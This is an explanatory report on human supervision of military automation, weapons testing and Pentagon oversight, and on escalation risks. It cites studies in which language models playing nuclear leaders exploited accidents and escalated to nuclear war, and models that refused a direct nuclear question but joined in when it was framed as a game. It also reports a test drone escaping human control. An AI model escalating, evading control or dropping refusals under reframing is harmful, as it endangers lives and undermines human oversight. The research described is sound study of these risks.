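According to Hawley, the Army made these difficulties worse after the 1991 Gulf War by using less experienced Patriot crews and giving them less training. The Army's inquiry later criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. Crews learned to follow a procedure correctly, which is little help when the procedure starts from a false track.

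The inquiry also recommended reprimanding the officer whose order to ready the launchers led to the shooting down of the Navy F/A-18. It found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the evidence was much easier to recognise afterwards and the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Army then changed its training to include similar incidents and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It also increased oversight of decisions to fire. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of mistake were still happening in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

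Hawley does not say how often Patriot crews catch the system's errors. Experiments on people who receive advice from a machine give more precise figures, but under very different conditions.

### Changing an answer on a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

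Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the chance of a change was about 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. People seem to become more willing to follow AI as they gain a little familiarity with it, then warier as they gain more.

People were three to four percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. These rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of a poor view. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

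In the later study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

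Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. In each trial, participants saw eight greyscale pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

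The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Before hearing the robot, the laboratory group had been right 72% of the time and the online group 65%, so most of the robot's objections were wrong. In the trials where it disagreed, accuracy fell to 54% in the laboratory and 41% online.

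The robot also made people more confident when it agreed with them. Participants who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer could be falsely reassured in the same way when software agrees with a mistaken first impression.

The experiment did not include a human adviser, so it can't show whether people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person. Participants also had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their memory, nobody told them whether they had been right, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were.

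### When people can see for themselves

The size of the effect seems to depend on whether people can check the answer themselves. Holbrook's participants could not look at the missing symbol again, but the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. People in an Australian experiment had an even better view.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone or camera. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but they were ordered to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

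Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the participants' decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) limits this finding to fairly simple situations in which people are confident of what they see. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

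If people are less likely to follow wrong advice when they can see clearly what they are judging, a gunner with a good camera may catch more of the software's errors than an officer reviewing a list of coordinates. The officer cannot see who owns a building or who sleeps there, and may have little information beyond the software's summary. But these experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, so they do not prove that the clearer view caused the different results. A proper test would give the same people the same advice with clear and unclear pictures.

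### Rejecting advice that is right

Supervisors can also make the opposite error and reject correct advice because it comes from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion. If the reviewer in the earlier model wrongly rejected 10% of the 950 correct proposals, 95 real targets would escape. Such misses matter most in missile defence. Hawley warns that operators there who trust the system too little may restrict it so tightly that a large attack overwhelms them.

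The largest experimental study with military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found this kind of distrust. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

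In a study by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study (*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

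This is evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. It does not show that they catch the machine's mistakes, because a reviewer could trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer and still approve most of the software's errors. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the number of wrong proposals that participants rejected. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the study as an experimental survey, so participants also knew that no one would die.

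Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the comparison group in 45%, which would make this error far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which gives about 519 trials with advice, and the researchers counted 516. Their count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets kept their answer because the AI had agreed with it.

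They also give the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, although the ship's crew seem to have misread correct data from Aegis rather than rejected its advice.

People may also distrust the machine for moral reasons. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some participants doubted the machine's moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own view. This distrust is reasonable when the machine advises on how many civilian deaths are acceptable, but it is a poor reason to ignore a correct reading of an aircraft's altitude.

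### Training and better displays

The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they don't measure its effect, because nobody assigned some cadets to a course on AI and others to a different course. The cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the other group, and they took the test three years after that group, when chatbots had made AI much more familiar. Their advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so something else about them may explain it, such as military discipline or greater effort.

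The earlier survey also suggests that short courses could be risky. If people with a little knowledge of AI follow it most readily, a brief introduction could make some officers trust it more without teaching them to spot its errors. This is a guess based on a comparison between different people, and an army could check it by testing the same officers before and after a course.

Displays could show how uncertain the software is about each proposal. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they said it was still in testing (4.6%). The comparison group hardly reacted to the descriptions. Cadets therefore pay attention to information about reliability, which helps if the information is true. In this experiment it was false, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely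 to be wrong. A display that overstated the software's certainty could mislead the people who read it most carefully.

An explanation of why the software chose a target might help a reviewer more than a score, because the reviewer can check the reasons. But explanations can make a wrong proposal more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. In the Israeli study, more detail increased trust in the software relative to human officers. Researchers would have to count approvals of right and wrong proposals separately to find out whether the added detail also improved decisions.

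### Forced delays and second reviewers

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for a set time before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They did not test these measures on their drone task. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI, but its participants were planning healthy meals.

The experiment suggests that making people commit to an answer first is not enough. Every participant gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. A longer delay might help if people used it to look for new information, but there was none to find in that task.

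How much a delay matters depends on the job. Ten extra minutes for each of 1,000 proposed targets would take about 167 hours of staff time, which an army could provide if it accepted a slower campaign or assigned more people. For the ship's officer with 40 seconds to decide about a missile, even a ten-second pause would use a quarter of the time.

A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of the remaining errors would cut wrong approvals from 20 to 8. As with the reviews of the Minab school, most of that benefit disappears if both reviewers rely on the same outdated database. In the earlier example, the second reviewer would only cut wrong approvals from 38 to 33. Giving the second reviewer a recent satellite picture could help more than adding a third reviewer who uses the same database.

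Colleagues may also check each other less when a machine's output seems certain. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment with flight crews given incorrect automated cues. They followed the wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists and talked less with each other before deciding. An army could guard against this by having reviewers record their judgments separately before they talk, though none of these studies tested this with targeting staff.

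A second check also works only if the people using it understand what each command does. In 2003, for example, people misunderstood what the "ready" order to the Patriot launchers would do.

### From students to combat crews

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble the way armed forces identify real targets. The results still show that uncertain people can defer to useless advice even when they take the consequences seriously. But a commander can learn almost nothing from a rate of 58% or 67% about how often a trained crew would do the same.

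The West Point cadets and Australian trainees are closer to the people who will use these systems, and many of them will become officers. They have less experience than a serving crew chief, but may have had more recent teaching about AI. The Israeli study is the most relevant to target lists because its participants were military personnel using a realistic copy of an actual system. It is less relevant to air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to respond to a moving track.

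Short experiments also leave out the boredom that worried General Vane. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the participants knew that every round needed a decision. A Patriot operator may watch correct classifications for weeks before a false one appears. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the machine's advice was wrong about half the time or was unrelated to the truth. If people become less watchful when errors are rare, these experiments could overstate how well people supervise machines on a long shift.

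They also tested only whether people followed bad advice. A supervisor can fail to act because the machine gave no warning, for example when software misses a civilian beside a target. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure such errors.

Real danger could change the results in either direction. Fear and fatigue might make a crew rely more on the machine, while knowing that a mistake would kill people might make them check more carefully. Procedures can also lead to errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a force's procedures call for more trust in AI than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the people who wrote the procedures. A sceptical reviewer might recognise a doubtful target and approve it anyway because the procedure requires it.

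## Testing and approving weapons that act on their own

An army that can't count on supervisors to catch a weapon's errors needs to know how often the weapon makes them. An artillery shell behaves much the same wherever soldiers fire it, so engineers can learn most of what they need to know on a test range. An autonomous weapon reacts to what its sensors detect, so its error rate can change when soldiers take it from a desert to a town.

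### Too many situations to try

Suppose engineers want to test a drone that searches for military vehicles. They list 6 kinds of terrain, 6 kinds of weather, 4 levels of light, 10 types of vehicle, 5 flying heights and 8 viewing angles:

6 × 6 × 4 × 10 × 5 × 8 = 57,600 combinations

Testing each combination once would take almost eight years at 20 flights a day, and the list still leaves out smoke, decoys and passing school buses.

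Engineers can shorten the list by making sure that every pair of conditions, such as fog and low flight, occurs together at least once. That takes roughly 80 to 100 flights. It should reveal a failure that happens whenever the drone flies low in fog, but it could miss one that requires three conditions together, such as a certain truck seen from behind in snow.

A simulator could run all 57,600 combinations quickly, but it contains only the objects and faults that its programmers thought of. If every friendly jet in a simulation answers identification queries, the simulated air defence will never be tested against a jet like the Tornado shot down in 2003, whose identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing. Engineers can check a simulator by flying a few hundred of the same cases for real. If the results agree, they have more reason to trust the simulator's other results, mainly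 for conditions close to the ones they flew.

Software updates change a weapon after engineers have tested it. When a program follows written rules, engineers can often trace which behaviour a change will affect. But retraining a neural network can alter its response to almost any picture, so a version that has learned to spot trucks in snow may get worse at spotting them on sand. Engineers can catch many such losses within hours by running the new version on old recordings, but recordings can't show what would have happened if the new version had steered the drone somewhere else. If a manufacturer updates the software every month and a full set of test flights takes six weeks, soldiers will always be using a version that engineers haven't finished testing.

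### What a clean test proves

Even a weapon that passes every trial may have a failure rate that matters in war. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

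p ≈ 3/n

After n clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but the test can't show that. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so testers would then need roughly 47,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

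A test could easily miss a rare error. In 2003, Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or one in 20,500. At that rate, a test with 300 friendly flights would have had a 98.5% chance of ending without a mistake.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the weapon's actual use. If testers divide 300 failure-free trials equally among ten kinds of terrain, the 30 in towns show only that the failure rate there is below 10%. And 30,000 video frames from one flight over a village are not 30,000 independent trials, because the same barn appears in thousands of them.

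Supporters of autonomous weapons could fairly reply that no army puts a soldier through 30,000 trials. Unlike soldiers, all copies of a drone can run the same software, so a trial of one is evidence about all of them, though they also share the same mistakes. A drone can fly without a warhead and record which vehicles it would have attacked, so testing 30,000 decisions about trucks may be affordable. Intercepting thousands of real ballistic missiles is too expensive, so engineers have to rely more on simulations and tests of individual parts.

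### From the test range to the front

Developmental tests usually come first. Engineers, often the manufacturer's own, check whether the weapon meets its specification, for example whether the camera can recognise a truck at the required distance and whether the drone stays inside its permitted area. Because they choose the conditions and know what is coming, they can find and fix faults more easily, but the weapon also appears to perform better than it will in a war.

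In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in realistic conditions, ideally against an opposing team that jams radios, hides vehicles and puts out decoys. These tests cover the crew as well as the weapon. An operational test of Patriot before the 2003 war might have shown that crews could misunderstand the order to make the launchers "ready".

Safety reviewers look for ways the weapon could hurt people by accident. They might ask whether a battery can catch fire, where stray bullets land, whether a jammer could interfere with an airliner, and what a drone does when it loses its radio link.

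Lawyers also have to review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.

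Lawyers can easily answer the question about aiming for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon they need test results from the places where the army means to use it. When the recognition software in the earlier example reported a target, it was almost always right during a missile attack at sea but usually wrong in a town, so lawyers might approve it for ships and reject it for towns. Approval doesn't make every later attack lawful, because the commander still has to judge the circumstances each time. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method for the review or require states to publish the result, so outsiders often can't tell how thorough it was.

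The Pentagon also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. After approval, the armed forces can keep monitoring a weapon in use, which gives them evidence from far more situations than a test range can offer. According to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the U.S. Congress, said in 2022 that AI systems need continuous monitoring in case new data make them worse. Monitoring is hard with a loitering munition, which destroys itself and any record on board. Unless it transmits its sensor data or someone inspects the site, nobody learns whether it hit the right target.

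### Ten AI projects at the Pentagon

In October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. According to the review, the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition. GAO surveyed ten of them, each from a different part of the department.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten officials who answered had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The tenets are six broad commitments from a 2021 memo on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time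 monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that they are not a formal department instruction.

The six officials who reported risks may have had the most careful teams, since a team has to look for risks to find them. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because engineers need to decide early what a weapon will record. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

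Ten projects are also too few to generalize from. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74% across all the Pentagon's AI projects. Some of the ten were surveillance or planning tools, not weapons.

The division responsible for promoting the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and give the council a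 charter, but a GAO representative said on 22 October that the Pentagon had not yet done either.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that testing and approval processes are too slow. He said in January 2026 that military AI would be a race, and that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". By contrast, the Government Accountability Office and the Pentagon's 2022 plan say responsible AI can speed up adoption, because soldiers adopt a system sooner if they trust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean AI that works in operations. For example, a target-recognition program that fails in fog can endanger the soldiers who depend on it as well as civilians.

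### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an independent office that oversees how the armed forces test major weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

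The order removed about half of the people working at the office. It left 30 civilian posts, 76% fewer than the 126 authorised. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes a GAO audit published in June 2026.

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left its list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track scheme for new weapons. Staff warned that the armed forces could use such schemes to avoid tests required by law.

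Staff also told GAO that they were now assessing weapons outside their fields and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This expertise matters for drones because jamming can prevent a person from stopping an attack.

GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since an office with fewer testers will find fewer faults. The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own test teams, but the cuts weakened the check by people who don't answer to the service that wants the weapon.

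Hegseth defended his wider changes to weapons buying in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers are in danger while they wait two extra years for a drone defence. But if the Pentagon skips a test that would have found a fault in it, the soldiers who use it bear the risk of that fault.

By August 2026 the test office had also removed its annual reports from public view, including reports that had been online for years. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is plausible, because many small facts can reveal a lot when combined. But the law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Outside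 experts can also no longer use the reports to check whether a weapon works as its supporters claim.

### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of defences against drones. In it, he tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo applies to counter-drone systems in general, whether or not they can fire on their own.

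Lawyers should generally complete a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to a Pentagon press release about its counter-drone memo, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memo doesn't change the rules for using these systems or permit anyone to compromise public safety, according to the release.

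The military reason for approving equipment quickly is that bases need protection now. In a corrected copy of the memo dated 5 November, Hegseth called small drones "the defining threat of our time", Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The deaths at Tower 22 and the drone flights over Langley support his concern, but faster approval alone would not have enabled either base to identify which drones were hostile.

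Statistics also support the memo's requirement to share results. If four services each run 75 trials of the same system without a failure, each can show only that the failure rate is below 4%. Their combined 300 trials can show that it is below 1%, as long as they tested the same version in comparable conditions. A fifth service that repeats a finished review of the battery or the fuse will probably learn nothing new.

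Test results on target recognition are harder to reuse. A gun turret that performed well at a desert base may encounter flocks of birds, hobby drones and light aircraft at a base near a town. The rule against repeat reviews would allow a new one only if officials recognised the move as a different use.

Ten days should be enough for lawyers to review a weapon that closely resembles one they have already approved. For a turret that selects its own targets, they may want more tests, perhaps in rain or near an airport. They could say they lack the information they need, but the memo would put them under pressure. According to ExecutiveGov, if an approval authority hasn't acted within 30 days, the person who requested approval must notify Hegseth's office, and any refusal needs a signed explanation. The corrected copy of the memo directs officials to record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

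The memo also allows interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. This could be a sensible way to get a defence to a base quickly while testing continues. For instance, a person might have to approve each shot until the turret has completed 3,000 clean trials. It would work less well if the interim approval kept being renewed and nobody finished the tests.

Software updates will make the rule on repeat safety reviews harder to apply. Retraining can change behaviour that engineers never meant to change, so they may not know whether an update has created a new risk until they have tested it. The services could test the system on a fixed set of recorded cases after every update and order a new review whenever the error rate rose above an agreed limit.

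## Whether faster automated responses could widen a war

If both sides have weapons that fire automatically, each could react to the other's shots faster than anyone can work out what started the exchange. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2018) calls this a "flash war". Engineers can test how one country's weapon reacts to a false signal, but rival countries won't test their weapons against each other before a war.

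Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was already speeding up military operations at the expense of human judgment, even in the nuclear domain, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026). But a fast automated response would widen a war only if several other things also went wrong.

### From a false alarm to an exchange of fire

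Suppose two hostile warships are 50 kilometres apart, near an island that both their countries claim. The first ship's software mistakes a weather drone for an attack and fires at it. The interceptor misses and flies on towards the second ship, whose software responds with an anti-ship missile. The first ship's software then launches one back.

At 300 metres per second, a missile takes 167 seconds to cross the 50 kilometres. If the ships' defences stop every missile and each ship fires back five seconds after one arrives, the ships will fire about ten missiles in half an hour. A president's staff might need that half hour to find out what happened and call the other capital. If officers took ten minutes to approve each response, the ships would fire only about two missiles in that time. If software fired back five seconds after detecting each launch, the ships could fire more than 30 missiles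 before the first one arrived.

| Step | What it requires | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A system fires on a false or ambiguous signal | Permission to fire without approval | Better identification, limits on range and area |
| The other side's system answers | Permission to attack as well as intercept | Purely defensive fire, human approval for attacks on ships or territory |
| The fighting spreads before leaders stop it | Other forces that join in, with weapons left to fire | Hotlines, caps on the number of launches, a working order to cease fire |

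The first step, a mistake by an automated system, has happened several times. Patriot's software labelled friendly jets as missiles in 2003, and people can make similar mistakes, as the Vincennes crew did with Iran Air 655. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, reports that a drone in a US Navy test escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. Limiting a weapon's range can keep a mistaken shot from reaching the other country's forces, because a gun with a range of 2 kilometres can't hit a ship 50 kilometres away.

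A small-scale version of the second step happened in 2003, when a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16 and the jet fired on the battery's radar. The exchange was easier to stop because both were on the same side. A radar-seeking drone such as the Harpy could make the same attack without a pilot, so a crew that switched on its radar to look for danger could be attacked.

A navy can stop one automated attack from triggering another by letting its ships intercept missiles automatically but requiring a person to approve any attack on a foreign ship. Waiting for approval does little harm if a ship's defences work, because it can still shoot back ten minutes later. If the ship is likely to sink before approval comes, its captain has a reason to want automatic retaliation.

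The fighting spreads only if other forces join in. A hotline helps only if the leaders believe each other and can stop their own weapons. Even within one navy, almost five minutes passed on the USS Gettysburg between the radio call to stop shooting and the order to cease fire.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) proposes an agreement, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. According to Breaking Defense, experts who played a tabletop game about uncrewed aircraft and vessels concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China doesn't.

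### Shooting down the missile or striking its launcher

The radar track that shows a defender where a rocket will land can also help calculate where it came from, so the defender can attack the launcher.

A mistaken interception usually wastes only an interceptor, unless it hits an aircraft. A strike on a launcher kills soldiers on the other side's territory even when the radar data is correct, so the other side may see it as a new attack. The launcher may also have moved before the strike, or be parked beside houses.

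Armies have good military reasons to strike launchers. Stopping 20 rockets may take 20 or more interceptors, while destroying the launcher after its first shot could prevent the other 19. The launcher may drive away within minutes, so commanders want to strike quickly. But if it needs five minutes to pack up, an officer has far more time to decide than the 40 seconds in the earlier example of an incoming missile. An army can therefore automate interception and still have a person approve the strike on the launcher.

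A strike on a conventional target can raise fears of a nuclear attack, because the same radars and command posts may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird imagines NATO sending swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help drive out an invasion force. Leaders in Moscow might mistake this conventional campaign for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, which would give them a reason to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

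Some interceptors are also hard to describe as purely defensive. Golden Dome's planned orbital interceptors, for example, could hit a satellite launch by mistake.

### The stock-market crash of May 2010

Scharre's term comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs helped cause a plunge in American share prices. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion. According to Defense One (2015), the programs interacted so quickly that they effectively determined their own course. Regulators later updated the market's circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after a steep fall.

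The crash is a warning that a program can follow its instructions correctly and still contribute to a result nobody wants. Testing each program on its own could miss this. The same could happen with the two warships, even if their software responded exactly as their navies intended after the first mistake.

Missiles take minutes to cross distances that a trading order crosses in milliseconds, which gives people some chance to intervene. A ship also carries a limited number of missiles. But unlike a fall in share prices, the loss of a ship and its crew can't be reversed.

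A circuit breaker would also work differently in a war, because no authority can make two hostile navies stop firing the way regulators can halt all trading in a market. Either navy could program its ships to stop after three launches until an officer approved more, but it would risk being the only one to stop. It could reduce that risk by limiting only attacks and letting its interceptors keep firing.

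### Wargames with people

The American research organisation RAND ran a wargame with human players for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game's designer, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance its power. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

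The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. In a crisis, a government might likewise switch to automatic fire as a threat and so make an accident more likely, a danger that the two-ship example leaves out.

A single game can show how people might get into such a situation, but not how likely that is. Its designers set out to explore whether decisions made at machine speed could cause escalation, which may have drawn the players' attention to that danger. Laird co-wrote the study, so his warnings don't independently support it.

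He does identify a problem that speed alone doesn't explain. If an enemy reduced its attacks to signal that it wanted to talk, weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond by attacking harder. A commander could make the same mistake, but would at least know about any diplomatic message sent with the lull.

### Wargames with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. In each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to that model.

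Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but Payne set how often they happened, so the figure doesn't show how common real accidents would be. With two players and an average of about 16 turns, a 6% chance of an accident on each move would be enough to produce it.

The models could not tell an opponent's accident from a deliberate attack, and some tried to benefit from their own accidents. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to "escalate unpredictably". GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times through an accident, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a large nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

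No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The game always ended with a winner, which may have discouraged conceding. In a real conflict, leaders on both sides can sometimes claim success after a compromise.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was a fixed final turn, which limited the number of moves without shortening the time to think. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a ship's officer would act with seconds to decide. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

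Other experiments suggest that escalation depends heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the question. In an earlier simulation described by Stanford HAI, all five language models escalated in some way. The worst was the only one that developers had not trained with human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the model's answers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites another comparison in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

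*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a crisis game for nine language models. Several of them refused to answer when researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model that refuses in a safety test may therefore still take part in a planning exercise.

We can learn little from these experiments about the software that fires a ship's interceptors, because its country's reputation isn't one of its inputs. They are more relevant to officials who might ask a language model for advice in a crisis. Payne cites a study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But Payne's game had no human leaders, so it didn't test whether leaders would follow a model's advice. League and Dawson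 (2026) ran their own game between two AI-controlled nuclear powers, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of the escalation is still unknown.

### How drones and defences could calm a crisis

Uncrewed weapons may make a crisis less dangerous because losing one kills no crew. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this with nearly identical wargames in which another country shot down the players' aircraft. The aircraft was a drone for some groups and had a crew for others. He reports in War on the Rocks that the groups that lost a drone tended to escalate less.

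A real case fits this finding. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, when relations were already tense, and no wider war followed. The World (2022) attributes this mainly to the drone having no crew, though a single case can't rule out other reasons for restraint.

Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones make countries use force more often. Calmer reactions to each incident therefore don't guarantee fewer wars. In a hypothetical case, if a country had 30 incidents with drones instead of 10 with crewed aircraft, and the chance of each one escalating fell from 10% to 4%, the expected number of escalations would still rise from 1 to 1.2.

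The calming effect also requires a person to decide how to respond. A leader may decide that a lost drone isn't worth a war, but a system that automatically fires back at whatever shot the drone down leaves the leader no time to make that choice.

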